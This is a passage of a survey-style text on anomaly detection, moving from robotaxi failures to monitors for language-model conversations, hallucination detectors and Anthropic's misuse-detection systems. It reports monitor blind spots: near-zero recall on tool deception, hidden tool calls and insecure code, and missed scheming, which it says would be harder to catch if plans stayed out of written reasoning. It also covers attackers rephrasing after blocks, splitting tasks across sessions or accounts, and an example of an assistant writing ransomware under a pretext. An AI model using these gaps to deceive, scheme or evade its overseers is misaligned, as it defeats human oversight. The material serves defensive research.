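Uber had good reason to fear false alarms, even though its solution was unreasonable. When a car travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) brakes as hard as it can for a shadow, a car following one second behind is 30 metres away. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, their car travels 45 metres before it starts to brake, so the two cars collide even if both brake equally hard. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and other vehicles had rear-ended them in 25 of these. The NTSB does not attribute those crashes to needless braking, but the crashes show that other drivers often fail to stop in time behind such a car.

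A graded response makes false alarms less harmful. When an alarm is uncertain, the car can slow gently while it collects more evidence. At 30 m/s, one second of braking at 2 m/s² shortens a later hard stop from 64 to 56 metres and warns the driver behind early. The car brakes hard only if the detection persists or another sensor confirms it.

When a car's normal plan is no longer reliable, the car needs a fallback manoeuvre that leaves it in a safer state. It can slow down, stop in its lane, or pull over, and it can ask remote staff for guidance. Uber's software had such a fallback for leaving the mapped area. It warned the operator in advance and slowed the car gradually if she did not respond. For a sudden fault, the NTSB describes only an audible alert.

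No fallback manoeuvre is safe everywhere. Stopping is usually fine in a quiet street but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing. Pulling over is safe only if the shoulder is clear, and the car may have to check this with the same sensors whose readings triggered the fallback.

Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can settle some of these doubts. Unlike a shadow or a patch of sunlight, a box in the road reflects pulses from above the road surface, so the car can detect it without knowing what it is. Lidar also works in the dark. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, but she became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before. Software relying on that camera alone would have had barely enough time to stop the car.

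Lidar has trouble with small, distant objects. Beams 0.2 degrees apart are 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres, so a small box may reflect one pulse or none. Cameras have much finer resolution but need light and contrast. Chan and colleagues tested their camera-only detectors on a collection of small obstacles recorded with both cameras and lidar, often in poor light, and even the best detector missed more than four fifths of them. Researchers have also begun to test anomaly detection on three-dimensional data. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a dataset used for this, called Spotting the Unexpected.

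Combining sensors makes errors more independent, but the car still needs a rule for when they disagree. Braking whenever any sensor reports an obstacle produces every sensor's false alarms, while waiting until all agree means missing any obstacle that even one sensor misses.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had a different kind of failure in November 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, which slows all the traffic behind them. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless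 freeway rides in all its markets. The company says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

In the traffic break, the car seems to have failed at choosing what to do. It presumably detected the patrol cars, since it tried to get around them, but it seems not to have recognized that they were holding everyone back on purpose.

The construction closures are harder to judge. After similar incidents in the spring, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cars wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is an error of judgement. The second is one of perception, though the cars may still have seen the cones, because a car can detect every cone without recognising that together they close a lane. Waymo planned new software to detect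 and avoid construction zones, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering closed lanes. The public accounts do not establish which cause was responsible in November.

Anomaly segmentation would help little here. Cones are not among the 19 Cityscapes classes, so a good detector might mark every cone. But the danger is in the lane beyond them, which may look like ordinary empty road and contain no anomalous pixels. A detector that flagged cones as anomalies would also raise an alarm at every harmless roadside repair. The car's software needs to be trained on what a row of cones means, which is possible because construction zones are common enough to provide examples.

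Two other recalls fit the same pattern to different degrees. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had responded to the bus, so the fault was in what they did next. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came upon an impassable flooded stretch of road in April 2026. Flooding suits anomaly detection better because water can make the road surface look unusual, but the detector would have to distinguish a deep flood from a harmless puddle.

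Despite these incidents, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, cautions in Sataua's article that Waymo's software keeps changing, so data from older versions may be poor evidence of how the current one performs.

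Such averages are also a poor guide to errors that many cars share. When one human driver misreads a closure, drivers elsewhere are unaffected, but thousands of cars running the same software can all make the same mistake. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed freeway lanes that led to the November recall. With no final fix available, Waymo kept its driverless cars off freeways altogether. This protects road workers even if the cars never learn to recognise a closure, but Waymo could take this step only because the first incidents were harmless enough to learn from.

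## Monitoring language model conversations for unfamiliar failures

A conversation can go wrong even when every part of it looks ordinary. For example, an assistant's message "your payment went through" reads the same whether or not it is true. Researchers have still tried to catch such failures by measuring how unfamiliar a conversation looks, mostly with two kinds of score.

The older kind is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens (words or word fragments), it is

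$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to guess among 20 equally likely tokens. Harmless text about a rare subject also has high perplexity. Some researchers correct for this by comparing a general model with one fine-tuned on familiar data. Rare words are improbable under both models, so their effect largely cancels out, but running two models costs more.

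The other kind of score uses distances between activations. In 2021, Podolskiy and colleagues took the Mahalanobis detector from image classification and applied it to transformers, the networks behind modern language models. Uppaal and colleagues reported in 2023 that pretrained transformers could detect text from a foreign domain almost perfectly without further training. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and describes the paradox that fine-tuning a model for a task can make it a worse detector. Fine-tuning can break up the clusters that familiar texts form, and foreign texts then fall into the gaps.

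Text from another domain is much easier to recognise than the start of misbehaviour by an assistant. Researchers had applied OOD methods to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. But according to Feng and colleagues, nobody had tested whether these methods help monitors catch a wider range of failures, such as deception and flattery.

### Seven failures left out of training

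Such a test is hard to build because companies train their guard models on enormous safety datasets. It takes a lot of research to find a failure that is new to these models, and the next generation will probably have trained on it. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow dataset and testing them on known failures that it leaves out. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. (The materials benchmark of the same name is unrelated.)

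The main training set has 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of requests to an AI assistant. A language model wrote answers with varying levels of harmful intent, and a second model judged how harmful each answer was, which sorted the conversations into safe and unsafe. The benchmark then tests seven other kinds of failure. The first four have unfamiliar prompts, and the last three have familiar prompts but unfamiliar answers:

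- jailbreaks
- false reports about tools, where the assistant invents a tool or says that a failed call worked
- hidden tool calls, such as emailing out the user's data while checking whether 17 is a prime number
- insecure code
- scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning sets out a malicious plan
- extreme sycophancy, such as admiring a user who claims to have murdered 13 people
- controlling answers, which subtly push the user towards harmful behaviour

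To check whether the failures had leaked into the training data, Feng and colleagues used a language model to search samples of it for each one. They found few matches and attribute most of these to the language model's mistakes. The highest match rate was 7.8%, for controlling answers. The guard model also detects this failure best, so a little leakage may have helped it. The underlying models' pretraining data probably included descriptions of all seven failures, but Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly from later training.

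The guard model is a pretrained language model fine-tuned on these labelled conversations. For perplexity, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy to predict the text of safe conversations. For Mahalanobis distance, they used the guard model's own activations at the last token of each conversation. To get one score per conversation, they multiplied the detector's score $A(x)$ by a constant $\lambda$ and added the result to the guard model's score $G(x)$:

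$$S(x) = G(x) + \lambda\,A(x).$$

They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of familiar, safe conversations exceed it, and chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce recall on familiar harms. They used no unseen failures to make either choice. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, the threshold is 6, and the guard model classifies two conversations as safe, with a score of −4 for each. A conversation at a Mahalanobis distance of 70 gets a combined score of 3 and raises no alarm. One at a distance of 105 gets 6.5 and raises an alarm, even though the guard model classified it as safe.

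### Better at jailbreaks, nearly blind to tool deception

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
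| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling answers | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The paper's main result is that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%. That average includes the familiar harms, although the paper presents it as recall on unseen failures. For the seven unseen failures alone, average recall rose by a similar amount, from 31.3% to 39.2%. The monitor therefore still misses about three in five of the failures it was built to catch.

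The gains are also very uneven. Jailbreaks account for much of the improvement, while recall on insecure code and both kinds of tool deception stays near zero. Even with both detectors, the monitor missed nearly half of the scheming conversations, though such conversations look easy for a human reader to recognize. In one example, the assistant writes that its goal is to encourage self-harm without making this obvious. A model that left its plan out of its written reasoning would presumably be harder to catch.

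Adding detectors helped least at the strictest false alarm rate, 0.5%, where it raised average recall by at most 2.3 percentage points. At 2%, adding Mahalanobis distance raised it by 12 points, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would need a rate far below even 0.5%.

Two other approaches did worse. An ensemble of five guard models had an average recall of 37.1%, slightly lower than a single model's, because its members nearly always agreed. Feng and colleagues also asked general instruction-following models to rate conversations from 0 to 100 against a written set of principles. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model had an average recall of 18.2%, and the other five models caught nothing. These models sometimes gave safe conversations very bad ratings. If more than 1% of safe conversations get the worst possible rating, no threshold can keep false alarms at 1% and still catch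 anything.

### How averaging hides a short anomaly

Perplexity helped detect sycophancy, because flattery fills the whole answer with unusual words, but not tool deception, where only a few tokens are unusual. In one test conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator instead. Feng and colleagues found that very few tokens had high perplexity, so averaging over the conversation diluted the signal.

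Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, and an ordinary token has a loss ($-\log p$) of 1. If ten tokens in a strange tool call have a loss of 6, the average loss is

$$\frac{190 \times 1 + 10 \times 6}{200} = 1.25,$$

which gives a perplexity of 3.5, compared with 2.7 for an ordinary conversation. If flattery instead raises the loss of 100 tokens from 1 to 2, the average is 1.5 and the perplexity is 4.5. With a threshold of 4, the detector flags the flattery and misses the tool call, although the tokens in the tool call were much more surprising.

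A detector could use the most surprising token instead of the average, but names and numbers are surprising in harmless conversations too. This method would also miss some false reports. In another test conversation, a tool returns an error and the assistant tells the user that their playlist is ready. That sentence is probably predictable, because assistants usually write something like it after a tool call. To detect the false report, a monitor has to compare the sentence with the error message.

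Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness. When Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest guard model, familiar conversations fell mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling answers fell along the same line, so their distance from the training data added little. Tool conversations and insecure code lay further away, and recall on these improved most in relative terms. However, recall started near zero, and for insecure code it rose from 0% to 3.2%.

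Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard model's activations lose distinctions that its training did not require. Li and colleagues made the same argument about a classifier whose training did not require it to tell dogs from cats.

### Larger models and broader training

Feng and colleagues also tested whether larger monitors catch more failures. With Qwen2.5, another family of open models, the guard model's average recall rose from 29.3% at 1.5 billion parameters to 36.0% at 32 billion. Adding both detectors raised these figures to 36.7% and 43.5%. The smallest model with detectors slightly outperformed a guard model about 20 times its size, both on average and on the seven unseen failures alone (29.9% to 28.5%). The perplexity detector requires a second small model, but the pair still takes far less compute to run than the large one.

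In the Gemma models, by contrast, average recall with both detectors fell from 45.7% to 40.8% between 9 and 27 billion parameters, which was only 0.4 points better than the larger guard model alone. Feng and colleagues suspect that the training settings, which were the same for every size, did not suit the largest model. They expect the improvement with size to continue in much larger production systems, but the evidence for this is weak because they tested only three sizes in each of two families, and one family showed a reversal.

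An alternative to novelty detection is to train the guard model on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues added six of the seven failures to the training data of the 9-billion-parameter guard model and tested it on the seventh, leaving out each failure in turn. Recall rose from 37.1% to 81.6% on scheming and from 2.8% to 40.7% on hidden tool calls, but reached only 1.9% on insecure code. Average recall over the seven failures was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the narrowly trained guard model with both detectors.

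Part of this gain comes from similarities between the test sets, such as the two kinds of tool deception. To separate this effect from the benefit of variety, Feng and colleagues trained guard models with one added failure each, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six relevant models flagged it. The broadly trained model did much better than this group on scheming and hidden tool calls, but worse on jailbreaks (61.2% compared with 68.6%) and about the same on most other failures. They conclude that variety helps with only some unseen failures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the broadly trained model, because six models that each flag 1% of safe conversations can together flag up to 6%.

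Commercial guard models have much broader training than the ones in MOOD, so a detector's practical value depends on how much it would add to a broad guard model. On jailbreaks, the narrow model with detectors scored 70.0%, compared with 61.2% for the broad model without them. This suggests that detectors may catch some cases that broader training misses.

### Twenty examples of Swahili

The Mahalanobis detector is very sensitive to harmless novelty. With it, the monitor flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations described in the first section, compared with 10.9% when perplexity was the only added detector. The same Mahalanobis monitor flagged only 1.8% of the insecure code. Image detectors have a similar problem, since they often respond more strongly to changes in style than to new kinds of object.

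Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data. False alarms on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on harms stayed at 44.8%.

A rough calculation shows how so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose the detector learned from $N$ = 40,000 safe conversations, and using Swahili shifts the activations by a Mahalanobis distance $D$ in one particular direction. Adding $n$ Swahili conversations increases the measured variance in that direction, so the shift now counts as a distance of about

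$$D' = \frac{D}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{n}{N}D^2}}.$$

If $D$ is 100 and $n$ is 20, $D'$ is about 41. However large $D$ was, $D'$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{N/n}$, or about 45.

This is an easy way to fix a false alarm that someone has already noticed and checked. But by the same calculation, it should also make harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar, so the guard model would have to recognise them on its own. Each such addition can therefore leave a gap in detection, as can the exclusions that security teams write for their detection rules.

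### Learning only from safe prompts

Ganguly and colleagues report much better results. Their detector, T3, learns only from safe text and has no guard model. They argue that describing normal use is easier than listing every possible harm.

T3 passes each prompt through three sentence encoders, networks that turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then compares the prompt with $m$ safe reference prompts. Around each reference prompt $x_i$, it draws a ball $B_k(x_i)$ just large enough to reach that prompt's $k$-th nearest neighbour among the reference prompts. One feature records whether the new prompt $y$ falls inside any of these balls, and another counts how many contain it:

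$$\text{density}(y) = \frac{1}{km}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[y \in B_k(x_i)\big].$$

For the other two features, T3 draws a ball around the new prompt, extending to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the prompts under test. It records whether any reference prompts fall inside this ball and what share of them do. The three encoders together give 12 numbers for each prompt. A simple statistical model learns which values are normal for safe prompts and gives a high score to anything else.

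Ganguly and colleagues trained T3 on about 40,000 safe prompts and tested it on six collections of toxic text and hate speech. The better of its two versions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 and FPR95s of 2% to 19%. Without retraining, it also detected harmful prompts about programming and human resources with AUROCs above 0.99. On a multilingual collection of toxic prompts, the AUROC was about 0.98 in each of 14 languages. Running T3 while a small language model generated text slowed generation by at most 6%.

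The paper claims that T3 raises up to 40 times fewer false alarms than specialised safety models, but some of the commercial services it tested came much closer to T3. On one hate speech collection, T3 had an FPR95 of 3.5%, compared with 10.7% for Perspective API, a commercial service that rates toxicity. On a collection of public comments, Perspective API did slightly better, with 14.1% compared with 17.2% for T3.

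T3 also did poorly on some plainly worded harmful questions. The version that did best on toxic text had an AUROC of 0.61 on BeaverTails and 0.58 on XSTest, two sets of safety prompts. Several guard models scored higher on both.

### Why the two papers differ

MOOD and *Trust The Typical* (T3) measure slightly different things. MOOD tests whole conversations, in which the assistant's answer may be the only problem, while most of the T3 tests use single prompts. MOOD reports recall at a 1% false alarm rate, and T3 reports AUROC and FPR95. But these differences seem too small to explain why one paper finds near-perfect detection and the other finds almost none for several failures.

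Better encoders don't seem to be the explanation either. Ganguly and colleagues applied plain Mahalanobis distance to text embeddings and got an AUROC of 0.73 on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, and 0.27 on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The AdvBench result means that harmful requests usually looked more typical than safe ones. Larger encoders also made T3 worse, raising its FPR95 on OffensEval from 2% to about 40%. In MOOD, replacing the guard model's activations with those of the original pretrained model reduced average recall from 44.8% to 39.4%, the opposite of what the fine-tuning paradox would suggest.

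T3's features explain more of the gap, because two of the four depend on which other prompts are in the test. Without those two, FPR95 rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35% in the paper's comparison. T3 is therefore partly a batch test, like those for hospital data. When a test contains thousands of harmful prompts from one source, they are close neighbours of one another, so the ball around each is small and contains few safe reference prompts. A single harmful prompt among ordinary traffic would have no such neighbours and would probably be harder to detect, though the published tests don't settle this.

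The choice of data probably matters too. In most of the T3 tests, the safe examples are instructions to an assistant, while the harmful ones come from other collections, including hate speech on Twitter. A detector can separate tweets from instructions without recognising hate. Several of these collections also contain harmless tweets, which would have made a good control. Harmful questions about human resources might also stand out because of their topic, in which case T3 would flag harmless questions on the same topic.

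In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) shows that classifiers can use a prompt's source as a clue to whether it is malicious. Fomin trained classifiers on a language model's activations to recognise malicious prompts from 18 datasets. Their AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. Another classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. T3 never trains on harmful prompts, so it can't learn that a particular source is harmful. But because it is a novelty detector, it can still flag a prompt whose source makes it unlike the safe training data.

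The multilingual result has a similar problem. The paper describes T3 as trained on English text, but in this experiment the safe prompts came from OpenAssistant, a collection that volunteers wrote in dozens of languages, and the harmful prompts came from a different collection. A detector that flagged every Korean prompt would score high on harmful Korean prompts, and a test like MOOD's harmless Swahili conversations would reveal this. But language can't be the whole explanation, because T3 scored about as well in English.

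Two further tests by Ganguly and colleagues used safe and harmful text that was more alike. On OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and safe prompts that sound dangerous, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.93 with an FPR95 of about 25%. This is evidence that it detects more than a text's source. On HH-RLHF, Ganguly and colleagues treated the answers that human raters preferred as safe and the rejected ones as harmful, and every method did about as well as guessing. They attribute this to the data, because even the preferred answers contain a lot of toxic language.

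The most likely explanation is that T3 does well when harmful prompts differ from safe ones in topic or source and arrive together, while three of MOOD's seven tests use the same kinds of prompts as its training data. This is an inference from two separate sets of experiments. Running T3 on MOOD's conversations one at a time would test it directly.

### Prompts from real users

A re-test of another detector shows what can happen when the safe data change. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) introduced MTK, which follows a prompt through the layers of a language model and checks which reference prompts lie closest to it. If $m_j$ is the number of harmful reference prompts that are closer than the $j$-th nearest harmless one, the value for a layer is

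$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j.$$

With $k = 3$, a harmless prompt might have counts of 0, 0 and 1, which gives 2.3. A harmful one with counts of 4, 6 and 8 gives 8. An outlier detector trained on harmless prompts then flags unusual sequences of these values. In the original paper, the detector had 95% recall with 5% false alarms on ordinary prompts for one model, Llama 2 7B.

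In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) reproduced the released detector's scores and then changed the harmless prompts. When they set the threshold to give 5% false alarms on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, the false alarm rate on harmless prompts from real chatbot users was between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead controlled false alarms better, but the detectors missed many of the attacks in some families, in some cases despite a high AUROC.

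Adding reference prompts that improved recall on one family of attacks could reduce it on others. Half of MTK's 1,600 reference prompts are harmful, so the method is only partly a novelty detector, and its performance depends on which harms its designers included.

This result also makes T3's false alarm rates less certain, because its safe test prompts came from the same curated collections as its training data, including Dolly. Real users' messages contain typos, fragments and pasted text, so a threshold that suits tidy instructions may not suit them. MOOD's 1% rate has the same limitation, since it applies only to conversations like those in training.

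### Made-up answers

Language models also make up false answers, which researchers call hallucination. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a kind of OOD problem. An image classifier with no aeroplane label still has to give an aeroplane one of the labels it knows, and a language model similarly has to choose a next token even when it does not know the answer. Choosing a token is a classification task with one class for each token in the vocabulary, so detectors built for image classifiers can be adapted to it.

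One of their scores measures how close the model came to choosing a different token. Let $z$ be the activations before the last layer, $w_c$ and $b_c$ the weights and bias for token $c$, and $\hat{c}$ the token with the highest logit. The distance that $z$ would have to move before token $c$ overtook $\hat{c}$ is approximately

$$D(z,c) = \frac{\big|(w_{\hat{c}}-w_c)^{\top}z + (b_{\hat{c}}-b_c)\big|}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}}-w_c\rVert}.$$

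The numerator is the gap between the two logits. If the gap is 3 and the difference between the weight vectors has length 1.5, the distance is 2. The method scales these distances by how far $z$ lies from the average training activations, then averages them over the alternative tokens and over the whole answer. A low result suggests an error. Usually only the developer can calculate the training average, so Liu and colleagues replace it with the point at which all tokens would have nearly equal logits.

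They tested this score on common-sense and mathematics questions with two models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters. It reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity, and added only about 2% to generation time. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the AUROCs were similar, at 0.65 to 0.81. These are useful improvements, but the detector is still weak. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.76 that falsely flags 5% of right answers catches only about a quarter of wrong ones.

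The method takes its scores from OOD detection, but it doesn't really test for novelty, because school arithmetic is familiar to any language model. Liu and colleagues count every incorrect answer as a hallucination, so they are measuring whether a monitor catches the model's errors, as Guérin and colleagues recommended for image classifiers. The approach may have less advantage when answers contain only a few tokens, as in TriviaQA.

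Averaging can hide a short error here too, such as one wrong digit in a long calculation. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) partly addresses this by measuring the entropy of the model's prediction at each token, which is high when many tokens seem plausible. The shape of the distribution of these values, including its tails, contains information that the average misses. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, a score that uses this information outperformed other methods that need only one answer and its token logits. It did about as well as methods that compare several generated answers.

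All of these scores depend on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues also tested their two scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer with a plausible misconception. The scores reached AUROCs of about 0.68, compared with 0.64 for perplexity. If a misconception appears often in a model's training data, the model may repeat it with little uncertainty, and the detector will then classify the false answer as reliable.

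## Finding misuse of deployed AI models

Companies that run language models find malicious users mainly by looking for known kinds of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a set of classifiers that each look for a specific type of policy violation during a conversation. Like the guard models in the previous section, these classifiers need someone to decide beforehand what to look for. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also run a much broader check, in which Claude models assess their own conversations. This check can cover harms that have no classifier, but it still looks for harm rather than novelty.

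### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports, with a one-sentence explanation, whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and what priority the case should have for human review.

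The check needs little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and the intermediate results are still in memory. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), citing Anthropic's work, reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026) that an assessment takes about ten tokens and adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model, while some separate classifiers use nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

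A second Ifeng article, *难怪Claude突然封号！* (2026), describes an example that Anthropic published. A user says that a company is testing its own defences and asks for a script that encrypts folders. The user then asks Claude to make the script delete the original files, leave a ransom note and spread to other computers. Claude writes all of it. In the hidden assessment that follows, Claude classifies the conversation as ransomware, records that it did not refuse, and gives the case the highest priority, 10.

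*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) objects that self-assessment relies on the same model that may just have been fooled, whereas a separate classifier is at least isolated from the prompt that fooled it. The ransomware example partly answers this objection, because Claude accepted the pretext in its reply but not in its assessment. But one example chosen by the developer can't show how often this happens, and O'Shei expects companies to keep independent checks too.

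The alarm in this example also comes only after the user has the script. Ifeng reports that when Anthropic tried using self-assessment to block attacks immediately, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Immediate blocking shows attackers which request was flagged, so they can rephrase it and try again. Anthropic therefore uses the assessments to find accounts to investigate later, which can stop someone who needs weeks of help but is too slow to stop someone who needs a single answer.

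### Another model as the yardstick

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false alarm rate. The stronger classifier is a language model given instructions, so these figures measure agreement between two models. They would equal recall on real misuse only if the classifier made no errors.

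Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier detects 800 of them. If self-assessment flags 78% of those 800, it catches 624. It might also catch some of the 200 that the classifier missed, so its true recall is between 62% and 82%. The low end seems more likely, because Claude learned to write its assessments from examples by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Ifeng notes that Claude can inherit that model's blind spots. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, since some "false" alarms may be misuse that only self-assessment detected.

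More capable models agree with the reference standard more often. In a test of four model sizes, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, again with 1% false alarms. It is less clear whether this will hold for new kinds of harm. To test this, Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the self-assessment training data. Recall on the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%.

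That result is far better than the near-zero recall on tool deception in the MOOD benchmark, but it is weak evidence about harms that nobody has foreseen. A model trained on much of the internet has already learned what fraud is, even if it was never shown how to report fraud in this format. The experiment does show that Anthropic does not need to collect examples of every harm in advance, provided the model has already learned why the activity is harmful.

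Discoveries in daily use are stronger evidence that the method is useful. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Ifeng describes a case in which a single customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Anthropic reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, Anthropic also used self-assessment to find a group that was automating scams with its programming tool, Claude Code. In these scams, fraudsters win a victim's trust and then take their money.

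Neither harm was new, but the existing classifiers apparently failed to recognise these cases. The expensive classifier used as the benchmark might have caught them if Anthropic had run it on every conversation, so much of the benefit may come from having a capable model check all the traffic cheaply.

### Grouping conversations to find patterns

At this scale, even a 1% false alarm rate produces far more flags than people can read. According to Ifeng, Anthropic's system groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team.

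Counting each user's flags over a day helps separate misuse from false alarms. Suppose a user has 20 harmless conversations a day, each with a 1% chance of being flagged. If the errors are independent, the user will get three or more flags on only about one day in 1,000. If another user seeks help with fraud in five of 20 conversations, and each of those five has a 78% chance of being flagged, that user will get three or more flags on 93% of days. But errors are not independent for a security tester whose work always resembles an attack, so the tester may get three or more flags every day.

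Grouping flags can't reveal a pattern in conversations that raised no flags. Anthropic's older tool, Clio, groups the conversations themselves, so nobody has to say beforehand what a suspicious one looks like. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a way to find usage patterns across millions of conversations without people reading them. Claude first summarises each conversation, then the system groups similar summaries and analyses the groups. The programmer Simon Willison explains that the system aims to remove private details long before people see the results.

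Suppose 3,000 accounts each ask for one cheerful review of the same hotel. Each request is harmless on its own, but together they suggest a campaign of fake reviews. Clustering can reveal this pattern even if nobody had anticipated fake reviews as a problem. A person or another model still has to judge the group, because 3,000 students asking about the same exam question would form a similar cluster. The Axios article *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) reports that Clio can help detect new threat actors, but calls distinguishing adversaries from ordinary users the biggest challenge.

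Clio's privacy rules also limit which threats it can reveal. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* lists minimum group sizes among Clio's safeguards, and rules out analysing the behaviour of any specific person or customer. If the minimum were 500 conversations, five people planning an attack could each have 100 conversations before reaching it. Clio is therefore better suited to finding common misuse than the rare cases that might do the most damage.

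### Misuse split into harmless parts

A user can also divide a harmful task into parts that look innocent. For example, they might ask for a program that lists the machines on a network in one session, a way to copy files in another, and a way to run a program remotely in a third. A network administrator might want any of these. A monitor that scores each session separately could pass all three, however accurate it is, because only the combination suggests harm.

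*Magnet* (2026) measures misuse spread across separate sessions by combining what the sessions produced. The researchers list the capabilities that a complete attack needs, weight them equally, and calculate the share that the user has obtained. They set the threshold for a harmful result at 50%. If an attack needs eight capabilities and three sessions supply two, one and two of them, the user has five of the eight, or 62.5%, even though no single session supplied more than 25%.

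A monitor in daily use has a harder task than the researchers, because it has to detect an attack without being told what the attack is or which sessions belong to it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes tasks split into parts among its roughly 6,200 records of model use, and labels when evidence of harm first appears. A fair test needs these labels because a monitor that raises no alarm before that point has not missed anything.

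Attackers can also spread the parts over several accounts. In a distillation attack, a company secretly collects a model's answers to copy its abilities. These campaigns often use networks of fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). An ordinary coding question becomes suspicious only if a monitor can connect it with a great many others.

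### Privacy and stored conversations

Connecting sessions requires storing them. Many companies in regulated industries use AI under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the replies. Checks under the older version of this arrangement examined one request at a time. Anthropic introduced 30-day storage with Fable 5 to compare activity over time and across accounts, but many business customers found this hard to accept.

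Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that the company released as a public beta in November 2026. The conversations stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and automated systems search a moving window of them for signs of serious misuse. If they find any, the customer gets a report called a Safety Case. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), these reports contain no prompts or replies, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers cannot review the conversations.

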